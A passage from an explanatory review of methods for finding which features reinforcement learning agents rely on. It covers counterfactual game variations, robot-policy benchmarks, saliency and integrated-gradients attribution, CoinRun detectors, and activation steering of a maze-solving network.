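Hiding the paddle breaks its link with the ball, but it also produces a screen unlike any the agents saw in training, so they may fail partly because the screen is unfamiliar. A second version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible and stopping it after each return, so that its paddle no longer tracks the ball on its way to the player. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) report in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that performance drops in that version too. Delfosse and colleagues also trained an agent with the opponent removed from its list of objects. It could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent,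 so hiding the paddle had not made the game too difficult.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle, stronger than the drop in score with a hidden opponent alone. Dillies and colleagues point out that giving an agent a list of objects does not solve the problem, because the paddle and the ball are as correlated in the list as they were on the screen. The agent stopped using the paddle only when the researchers removed that information.

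### Easier versions of Atari games

Many robustness tests make a task harder, so a lower score could mean either that the agent relied on a feature that changed or that the new task is too difficult. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule out difficulty by making games easier. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers change values in a game's memory while it runs.

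In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. A variation of Kangaroo removes the deadly monkeys and coconuts, and one of Space Invaders shifts the player's shields sideways by one or three pixels.

The researchers tested agents on 15 games, each in its original form and with one variation. They subtracted the random-play score for the same version of the game from each result, because random play can also score higher on an easier version. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based methods, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based methods did worse overall. IMPALA's average across a wider set of variations still remained above the human expert level, so a large relative drop did not always mean poor play.

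About 130 people played the same games (Blüml and colleagues give both 128 and 134). Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the variation for 15. From the original to the variation, scores rose on 13 games, fell slightly on Bank Heist and fell more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. Everyone played the variation last, so practice may have raised those scores and fatigue may have lowered them. The comparison still shows that most of the variations are not harder for people.

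The scores support the conclusion that the agents depend on something in the original games that the variations changed, but not Blüml and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Stopping the cars in Freeway changes their speed, their positions over time and the gaps between them, so a lower score doesn't show which of these mattered. An agent may also play worse because it has never seen a stationary car, even if it didn't follow any particular shortcut. For Pong, the readable decision tree provided evidence that the agent relied on a specific feature.

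Results from agents that received lists of objects instead of pixels narrow the possibilities a little. Colour changes had very little effect on these agents, as expected, since the lists describe objects by their positions. Most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. Agents with decision trees were least affected, with drops below 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, which makes the size of a drop hard to interpret.

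### Robots with moved objects and changed instructions

Researchers have applied similar tests to vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. A common benchmark is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Its standard evaluation reuses the training tasks with barely visible changes in where the objects start, and leading policies succeed more than 90% of the time.

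In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the air. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, it moved along nearly the same path as before. These changes were relevant to the task, unlike the one that altered the agent's choices in the search experiment, yet the robot's movements stayed almost the same. This suggests that it was not relying on features it ought to use.

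These cases are illustrative, but the researchers also measured how often the policies succeeded as they moved the target object away from its usual position. Two of the three policies, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded once the object was moved more than about 0.2 units. The third, π0.5, still succeeded sometimes at up to roughly 0.4 units. In the benchmark's main evaluation, which used 50 runs per task, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs on one group of tasks with changed positions, and the other two policies succeeded in none.

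If a robot succeeds less often after an object is moved, it may be relying on the old location, or it may not have learned the movement that the new one requires. The path of the arm helps distinguish these explanations. Zhou and colleagues saw the arm move towards the object's original position, which is hard to explain if the policy was locating the object correctly.

They attribute the failures to memorised movements. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor from an overlapping group of universities, describes the same three patterns but cautions that they do not show that memorisation is the cause. A robot that heads for the old location might be replaying a stored movement, or it might be aiming for a point at a fixed distance from the basket. Both would produce the same path in this test, and telling them apart requires either moving the basket as well or examining the network's internal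 activity.

The newer benchmark tests 17 policies on 42 kinds of change, 22 made before the robot starts and 20 made while it is working. Researchers reviewed recordings of the altered tasks in six rounds and discarded the invalid ones. The policies succeeded between 63.8% and 98.5% of the time on the unaltered tasks. Changes made beforehand cut each policy's average success by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, and changes made during the task cut it by 16.7 to 32.5 points. Comparing each policy with its own performance on the unaltered tasks, as *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) also does, keeps a generally weak policy from looking especially dependent on the changed feature.

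Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning had little effect on most policies. For example, π0.5 had a success rate of 93.3% with either wording. This could mean that the policy interpreted both versions correctly or that it ignored them. The meaningless instructions in the earlier benchmark help distinguish these possibilities, since a policy that follows instructions should behave differently when given gibberish.

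The timing of a change also matters. LingBot-VA, one of the stronger policies, succeeded 6.3% of the time when the camera settings changed before the task and 60.8% when they changed during it. But when the object's target position changed, the policy succeeded more often if the change came before the task (56.7%) than during it (29.2%). Testing a feature at only one point in a run could therefore overstate or understate how much the policy depends on it.

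Another experiment tested whether policies use what the camera shows after something has moved, by comparing live images with an image frozen just before the change. When the target object moved, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with live images and never with frozen ones. The benchmark's reported comparison implies that live images improved its success rate by 51.5 percentage points in undisturbed runs. The policy clearly relied on current images in familiar conditions, but they helped it very little once the object had moved. Because success was so close to zero, the test cannot show whether the policy failed to detect the new position or detected it but could not respond.

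Some of these weaknesses shrank with a little more training. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained π0.5 further on altered versions of eight tasks, with ten demonstrations per task, and then tested it on other tasks. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the robot's path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with altered camera settings, so one failure may be much harder to repair than another that looks similar.

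### Dependences that single changes can miss

A counterfactual test can find reliance only on features that someone thinks to change. Pong is in the most widely used collection of games for testing reinforcement learning, yet Delfosse and colleagues describe its shortcut as previously unknown. They found it by reading an agent's decisions. Large collections of changes make such discoveries more likely but don't guarantee them, and the collections become less useful as developers train against them, a risk Blüml and colleagues raise about their own benchmark.

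Changing one feature at a time can also miss a dependence when two features support the same choice, as the coin and the wall do. Researchers may need to change both together to detect it. But 42 kinds of change make 861 pairs, so they can usually test only a selection of combinations.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes some combinations of changes, and a few had much larger effects than the individual changes did. The policy π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two changes caused failures independently, it should succeed about 65% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. The other four policies in this comparison also fell to between 9.2% and 12.9%.

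The 12.5% result could reveal a shared weakness that appears only when both features change. But the evaluation used eight tasks, and 12.5% is one in eight, so the combined changes may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible and left one largely unaffected. Results for each task would help settle this, as would checking whether a person or a specially trained policy could still complete the tasks with both changes.

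## What do attribution maps show about the features an agent uses?

Researchers can use attribution to find features to test, because it scores every part of an agent's input at once. Even if they don't already suspect a particular feature, they can look for high scores in unexpected places. For an agent that plays from screen images, the scores usually form a saliency map, which is a heat map laid over the image.

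Most saliency maps come from one of two calculations. A gradient-based method uses a single backward pass through the network to calculate how sensitive one of its outputs is to a tiny change in each pixel. A perturbation-based method alters part of the image, for example by blurring a small region or painting over an object with the background colour, and measures how much the output changes. This takes a separate run of the network for each region, so one version described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) saves time by perturbing pixels in groups of five.

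The results differ for the wall-led agent in the coin game. It moves right with probability sigmoid(coin + 3 × wall), which is 0.982 when both objects are on the right and both variables equal 1. The gradient for each input is its weight multiplied by 0.982 × 0.018, or 0.05 for the wall and 0.02 for the coin. A perturbation that hides the wall by setting its variable to 0 lowers the probability by 0.25, to sigmoid(1) = 0.731. Hiding the coin in the same way lowers it by only 0.03.

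Both gradients are small because the agent is already almost certain to move right. The integrated gradients method avoids this problem by starting from a baseline, here with both variables at 0, and raising the inputs to their actual values in small steps. For each input, it averages the gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the total change in that input. The scores add up to the change in the output, here from 0.5 to 0.982.

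| Calculation for the wall-led agent | Wall | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Drop when the object is hidden | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Drop when the object moves to the other side (reliance) | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The attribution methods all score the wall above the coin, but they disagree about by how much, and none of them gives the agent's reliance. They can also give a substantial score to a feature that has almost no effect on the agent's output. The earlier agent with weights of 10 on the coin and 3 on the wall barely responds when the wall is flipped, but integrated gradients still gives the wall 0.12. That score comes from the early part of the path, where the coin's signal is still weak.

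The scores also depend on which output the researcher chooses, such as the policy or the critic. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applies saliency methods to networks that output the reward itself.

### Object detectors in a CoinRun agent

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients to study a CoinRun agent that failed about 1 level in 200 after roughly 2 billion time steps of training. The network had no memory and chose each action from a single 64-by-64-pixel image. They focused on its critic. Since only the coin earns a reward, the critic's output is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, with a small discount for delay.

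Hilton's team attributed the critic's output to a hidden layer, the third of five convolutional layers, rather than to pixels. A map of pixels would show which parts of the screen mattered but not what the network had detected there. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. This layer had 32 channels, and integrated gradients gave each one a score at each position.

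To make the scores readable, the team compressed them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the scores from a few thousand images into a table with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. The factorisation approximates each row as a sum of a few shared patterns, each multiplied by a weight of zero or more. Attributions can be negative, so the team put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. They then named each pattern by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. Some patterns responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left.

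These detectors helped explain individual failures. In one level, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent couldn't remember the buzzsaw, so it drifted too far right and hit it. The team also found errors in the critic. Its estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin detector. Another time it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the agent's own crouching figure had activated the buzzsaw detector. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. Hilton and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often the tool can explain a mistake.

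The team ran a stronger test by editing the network. Suppose v is the direction in the layer's activity that corresponds to buzzsaws. Multiplying the activity by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², where I is the identity matrix, removes only the part along v. The team built this operation into the next layer's weights in one copy of the network, did the same for left-moving enemies in a second copy, and ran each agent on 10,000 levels.

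| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw detector removed | Left-moving enemy detector removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several objects or another cause | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased the intended kind of failure. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the extra collisions with those moving right. Attribution to the critic had suggested what the detectors were, and the edits gave good evidence that the policy used them too.

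However, the buzzsaw edit did not completely blind the agent to buzzsaws. Making buzzsaws invisible to the original agent caused it to fail 32.20% of levels. The edited agent failed far fewer, so it must have had some other way of detecting them. A readable detector may therefore be only part of what the network uses to recognise an object.

### Readable features and varied training

Hilton's team found interpretable features only in agents trained on many different levels. In an agent trained on just 100 levels, the critic's value estimate rose smoothly, which suggested that the network had memorised how many steps remained. The features used for this estimate responded to irrelevant background objects.

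The team proposed a diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise at a level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies how objects are arranged but uses only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules. Consistent with the hypothesis, the team found interpretable features in the layer that located objects and had much more difficulty interpreting the other layers.

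To test the idea further, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents with each. Two researchers then judged whether eight features of each agent were interpretable, without knowing how many levels it had trained on. The averages below combine both agents and, for the interpretability judgments, both researchers.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
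|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The agents that coped best with unseen levels also had the most readable features, but the ratings were noisy. One judge gave an agent trained on 100 levels a score of 52.5%, while the other gave it 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how varied an agent's training was from the smoothness of the critic's estimates, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven.

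### Attribution after the coin moves

The coin was always at the end of the level in training, however many levels these agents trained on. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran Hilton's published agent on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent ignored the coin, except when it bumped into it by accident, and went to the end of the level. On ordinary levels, Hilton's maps had shown that the coin raised the critic's estimate. The agent had a recognisable coin detector and its critic appeared to assign value to coins, but neither fact meant that its policy pursued them.

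Hilton's team had already noticed that attribution could be hard to interpret. Some objects' scores had an unexpected sign, and the team's best guess was that correlations between features were responsible. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both work equally well in training but produce very different maps.

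jbkjr and Langosco then applied the same attribution tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. On ordinary levels, one feature had clearly detected coins, but now several features responded to them, some in combination with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground. The researchers describe this result as "somewhat inconclusive". When they tracked the critic's estimate through a single run, it responded far more strongly to the approaching right-hand wall than to the coin.

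Hilton agreed with jbkjr and Langosco that the agent was heading for the end of the level but questioned their attribution analysis. jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels both to select the most important directions in the layer's activity and to calculate the attributions. The original coin direction might still have contributed to the critic's estimate on those levels, but too weakly to be selected. Hilton suggested selecting the directions on ordinary levels and keeping them fixed when calculating attributions on the altered ones.

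Even with fixed directions, the coin's score could be lower because the detector responds less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or because the later layers give its response less weight. Activation patching could help separate these explanations. Hilton also noted that the coin's position was not the only change, because the altered levels came from a newer version of CoinRun without the grey squares that showed the agent's velocity. The mixed features were weaker evidence than they looked, because a feature that gives coins only a small weight can still have coins in most of its strongest examples.

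These objections leave it unclear what happened to the coin detector, but they do not affect the finding that the agent ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) avoided the selection problem by measuring the critic's output directly, and they found no discernible response to the coin. Their paper also revised the earlier conclusion that the critic and the policy had learned the same substitute goal.

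### Testing explanations by changing the game

Misreadings of this kind were a wider problem. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed earlier research that used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were too vague to test, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

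Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations using versions of the Atari games Breakout and Amidar in which they could rearrange the contents. Moving an object and letting the game redraw the screen produces a more natural image than blurring a patch, because a blurred patch may be unlike anything the network has seen.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks, and a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball reach the upper rows. A saliency map did not support the popular general claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. The tunnel was bright on the map, but if the claim were true, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel's saliency weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks one way and strengthened when they shifted them the other way. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent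 might still aim at tunnels in some places.

In Amidar, the player moves through passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent might be using the score to choose its route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it and made it count down. All four changes altered the agent's total reward over time, typically because it died early, but the score's saliency changed over time almost as it did in normal play. Correlations between the shifts in saliency and in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

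The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, since enemies close to the player seemed brighter in the saliency maps. Over 1,000 frames, correlations between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. Observers had therefore largely imagined the pattern. This doesn't show that the agent ignored nearby enemies, because the experiment measured saliency and not whether the agent avoided them.

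Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration but cannot explain behaviour by themselves. Their Amidar result supports both points. The map highlighted the score, an unexpected feature that did affect the agent's play, but it gave little indication of how the agent would respond when the score changed.

*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later found a similar problem in a driving simulator. It examined a method that learns to hide as much of the image as possible while keeping the agent's actions the same. The method highlighted the white lines on both sides of the lane and a yellow line in the middle. Removing the right-hand line sharply reduced the agent's reward and removing the left-hand one reduced it slightly, but removing the yellow line made little difference.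 The method still highlighted the yellow line after the researchers trained a new agent on roads without one.

They conclude that the yellow line was redundant. That is true for earning reward, but the agent might still have steered slightly differently without the line. Similarly, the new agent had never learned to use a yellow line, but the line's unfamiliar appearance could still have affected its actions. The experiment therefore shows that these maps can be misleading about which features matter for success, but it is less conclusive about which features influence the agent's choices.

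More recent evidence is more favorable to attribution, at least when researchers build an experiment around it. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, responded to Atrey's criticism by adding up each object's scores over 50 images and comparing the totals between agents. They mainly used relevance propagation, which passes an output's score backwards through the network and divides it among the units in each layer while preserving the total.

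The researchers trained ten agents to play Breakout with each of four reinforcement learning algorithms. The bricks received about 60% of the attribution in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, but only about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the others played about as well as before. Changes to the score display and the wall, which had received little attribution, had no measurable effect on any group. QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so the researchers could not have predicted this weakness from its score alone.

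Three other saliency methods also gave high attribution to the bricks. Attribution identified which agents would fail under a particular change, so the earlier pessimism about it was somewhat too strong. But the bricks are a legitimate part of Breakout, so only the colour test showed that some agents depended on an inessential property of them.

Beylier and colleagues also trained simulated arms to press the button whose colour matched a display. Attribution to the buttons was lower in agents trained with fixed buttons than in agents trained with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres (p = 0.009). The researchers suggest that the agents with fixed buttons had learned to rely on the feel of the arm's position instead of looking at the buttons. However, the agents with moving buttons performed the task much worse, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4, which could partly explain the difference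 in attribution. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones.

### Searching for decisions based on the wrong feature

Attribution may show that a feature contributed to a decision, but not whether a policy without it would do better. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, address this by changing the values of features and comparing the agent with policies that cannot see some of them. Their algorithm shares attribution's aim of finding which features matter, but it doesn't calculate an attribution map. It also works with a list of named features instead of pixels. There are four steps:

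1. Find critical states, where the agent's estimate of future reward is higher than in any state it could reach next. These are often moments just before it completes part of the task.
2. Train comparison policies that each see a different subset of the features.
3. Change one feature at a time in each critical state, and keep the changed states that the agent has rarely met. The novelty of a state is 1/√n, where n is the number of times it appears in the agent's recorded experience, or 1 if it never appears. The chosen threshold of 0.9 admits only states that appear at most once.
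4. Run the agent and the comparison policies from each changed state for a few steps. Flag the state if the agent does much worse than one of the others.

The comparison policies help show whether an agent fails because it relies on an artefact or because the task is impossible. If a change makes success impossible, every policy should fail. If a policy that cannot see a feature succeeds where the original agent fails, that feature probably misled the original agent.

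Gajcin and Dusparic tested the algorithm on a taxi that had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. They added a description of the passenger that correlated with the destination in training, and scrambled the destination so that the agent would learn to follow the description. The algorithm found 16 critical states and tried an average of 8.81 changes in each. It flagged the four states in which the taxi was about to drop off the passenger, one for each possible destination. It did not flag the pick-up states, where the destination was irrelevant.

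In a second test, an agent learned to follow the car in front and ignore the traffic lights. Of two critical states, the algorithm flagged the one in which the light was red but the car in front drove on. The agent needed to know the car's action to avoid a collision when the light was green, so removing that action from its input would not have solved the problem. The researchers instead trained a new agent to disregard the car's action only at a red light. The algorithm flagged no states for this agent or for a corrected taxi agent.

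These results show that the algorithm can recover dependences its designers planted. A naturally trained agent may mix the right and wrong features, which could make its failures less clear. Each added feature also doubles the number of possible comparison policies. The taxi's five features allow 32 subsets and the traffic task's six allow 64. Gajcin and Dusparic used only four and three of these, respectively, and examined the flagged states by hand. Searching only critical states reduces the work further, but it can miss a dependence that affects only the decisions between them, such as which way to turn at a junction.

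## Can editing an agent's internal activations reveal what drives its choices?

Researchers can test what a network uses by changing its internal activity while it runs and checking whether the agent chooses differently. One of the maze networks trained by Langosco and colleagues has become a test case for this approach. The agent is a mouse that starts in the bottom left corner of a maze and looks for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

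In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what determines which of two destinations a maze-solving network heads for. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It sees the whole maze as a 64-by-64-pixel image and has no memory.

### Which mazes send the mouse to the cheese

They first tested the mouse's behaviour in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the top right block and the route to it split off from the route to the corner. The routes split at what they call the decision square. Because the mazes have no loops, the mouse must choose a destination there. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes they kept.

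The researchers then used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Three distances gave stable results, and the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each one grew.

| Distance | Weight in the regression | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top right square | −1.41 | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | −0.58 | 81.9% |
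| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | −0.52 | 81.7% |

The regression on all three distances correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, and the mouse was more likely to seek the cheese when the cheese was near its usual place in training.

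The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is more surprising, because the length of the mouse's walk depends on the walls. If this distance matters, the mouse is responding to how close the cheese looks. However, it correlates at 0.89 with the number of steps, which makes their effects hard to separate, and leaving out either one barely reduces accuracy. Mini and colleagues are confident that the number of steps affects the mouse's decision but more cautious about the straight-line distance. When they ran the regression on 12 networks trained with cheese regions of other sizes, the other two distances had negative weights in every network, but the straight-line distance had a weight of zero in three networks and a positive weight in one.

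### Channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of values laid out like the maze, for a total of 32,768 values. The researchers moved the cheese around, inspected the grids by eye, and found 11 channels where the positive activity moved with the cheese.

Like a successful probe, this shows only that the network records the cheese's location. The researchers used activation patching to test whether the policy uses that record. They ran the network on one maze, replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from another maze, and let the remaining layers run. If later layers use these channels only to locate the cheese, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however different the walls are, but should often change the mouse's choice when the cheese is in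 different places.

Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places and in 11% when it was in the same place. The policy therefore uses the location recorded in these channels. The channels also appear to carry other information that affects its choices, since the replacement sometimes changed the action even when the cheese was in the same place.

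A broader measurement gave a less clear result. For every open square in 30 mazes, the researchers used the reliance formula to calculate how much the action probabilities changed.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, replacing the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location changed, while the effect of replacing the other channels was no larger. But replacing the cheese-tracking channels still had 70% as large an effect when the location stayed the same, so much of their influence on this measure came from something other than the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues point out that many tiny changes and a few important ones can produce the same average. Most squares have only one sensible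 way forward, so the result at decision squares is better evidence of how the mouse chooses its destination.

### Redirecting the mouse

The researchers next tried to steer the mouse by editing channel 55, one of the 11 channels. Cheese normally produces a value of about 0.6 at its location in this channel. They set a single value to 5.5, at the position matching a square they chose, and the mouse often headed for that square. Sometimes it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

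To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted each open square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route, so that long routes wouldn't score lower just because they have more steps. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels with a smaller value of 1.0 in each.

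The control was weaker than these scores may suggest. If a square is ten steps away and its score is 0.647, the mouse has only a 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%, chance of walking straight there, although it may still arrive after a pause or detour. The edit also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Placing real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they did not find.

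They also steered the mouse by subtracting a "cheese vector" from the layer's activity. To make the vector, they recorded the activity with the mouse at its starting square, deleted the cheese, recorded the activity again and subtracted the second recording from the first. Subtracting the vector at the starting square just gives the activity the network would have without cheese. Subtracting it everywhere else in the maze was a more informative test, because the mouse's new position changes the activity. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, subtracting the vector reduced the median probability of stepping towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03.

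Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. If the vector represented how strongly the mouse was drawn to cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often. A better explanation is that the vector represents that there is cheese at a particular location. Adding it changes little because the network already has that information, while subtracting it hides the cheese. Consistent with this, a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector usually had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image, but not in every maze.

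Alex Turner, who supervised the project, found a second vector by opening a path to the top right corner of a maze and recording how the network's activations changed. Adding this top-right vector in 100 mazes made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The top-right vector sometimes worked in other mazes too, although a vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger maze.

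Adding the top-right vector can make the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there, and Turner could not explain why. The vector therefore does not show which part of the network normally draws the mouse to the corner.

### Where the pull towards the corner comes from

In follow-up work on the same network, a researcher traced part of this pull to the last convolutional layer. The researcher made two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the route to the cheese began upwards in one and to the right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two mazes. When the cheese was in its usual region, high activity in this channel meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere, high activity predicted the correct direction much less reliably, yet the mouse still went up in 95%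 of 1,000 mazes where the channel was highly active. Another channel behaved similarly for moves to the right.

The researcher altered channel 121's activity in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner to test whether the channel contributed to the failure. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the edit. The channel therefore contributes to the failure, but it cannot be the whole cause, because the mouse still missed the cheese in almost half the mazes. The test also doesn't show whether the channel draws the mouse to the top right corner or just makes it move up, because weakening either tendency would help the mouse reach cheese at the bottom. Repeating the test with cheese in the top left corner would help separate these explanations.

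Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, offer some evidence that the top right corner itself influences the mouse's choices. In one maze without cheese, the mouse moved up with over 80% probability. They then built a maze in which it could move up or left, and moving left brought it closer to the corner, its apparent goal. It moved left with 96% probability.

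They also tested whether the mouse goes to the corner as a step toward reaching the cheese, in which case it should head for the cheese once it gets there. They placed the mouse in the corner with a simple path leading left to the cheese, but it moved left with a probability below 10% and down with a probability of about 51%. This result counts against the idea, but like their other results, it comes from a single maze.

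### One goal or several influences

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that features of the maze determine which one it pursues. The mouse often walks away from the cheese, which a single goal of reaching the cheese would not explain. A single goal of reaching the top right region would not explain its behavior either, because the mouse often leaves the route there to fetch cheese. Going to that region would also not have been enough in training, since the mouse still had to find the cheese within it. In some mazes, the mouse goes to neither place.

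Critics have questioned whether the edited channels represent a goal. Channel 55 may only record where the cheese is, in which case editing it would redirect even a mouse whose only goal was cheese, by giving it the wrong location. The researchers reply that by a "cheese-seeking motivation" they mean whatever part of the network's computation draws the mouse towards the cheese, and that this must ultimately consist of simple operations such as recording a location. They also suspect that different cheese-tracking channels make the mouse more likely to seek cheese under slightly different conditions.

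There is strong evidence that several influences compete to determine the mouse's choice. The locations of the cheese and the corner both affect it, and the researchers could weaken one influence while strengthening the other in the same run. It is less clear that each influence should be called a goal. The wall-led agent in the coin game also responds to both the coin and the wall, but it combines them in a single formula. A mouse that scored each route by its closeness to both the cheese and the corner could behave much like this one, and the experiments do not rule that out. Either way, asking whether the network learned to seek the cheese or the corner is too simple, because its reliance on each varies from maze to maze.

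### What an edit can establish

The coin game also shows what patching can reveal beyond what a probe does, and where edits can mislead. Suppose the coin and the wall are both on the right, so each agent below initially moves right with probability 0.982. Each agent's network records the wall's side in a readable form, as +1 for right and −1 for left. The table shows what happens when a researcher edits that record.

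| Agent, with its weights for coin and wall | Edit to its record of the wall | Probability of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the wall (4, 0) | Replace +1 with −1 | 0.982 |
| Wall-led (1, 3) | Replace +1 with −1 | 0.119 |
| Wall-led, using the larger of two copies | Replace one copy | 0.982 |
| Wall-led, using the larger of two copies | Replace both copies | 0.119 |
| Coin-led (3, 1) | Replace +1 with −1 | 0.881 |
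| Coin-led (3, 1) | Set to −9 | 0.002 |

Patching, unlike a probe, distinguishes the agent that follows the wall from the one that ignores it, because it changes only the wall-following agent's choice. If the edit replaces everything the activations encode about the wall and nothing else, its effect on the agent's choice equals the agent's reliance on the wall.

The agent with two copies shows how other components can compensate for an edit. Replacing either copy alone makes no difference, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the wall. An edit that changes behaviour is therefore better evidence than one that does not. The same problem affects ablation. When Hilton's team removed the buzzsaw detector from their CoinRun agent, the agent still avoided many buzzsaws. In the follow-up work on the maze network, blanking 16 apparently important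 channels in the last layer changed many of the mouse's action probabilities, but the mouse still went to the cheese in the maze tested.

The last row of the table shows how a strong edit can exaggerate a weak influence. The wall normally has little effect on the coin-led agent's choices, but a value of −9 outweighs the coin's influence. The value of 5.5 used in the maze study was also about nine times what cheese normally produces in channel 55. That edit shows that the channel can control the mouse, but not how much it does so in ordinary mazes. Patching is better for measuring that because it uses values the network actually produces.

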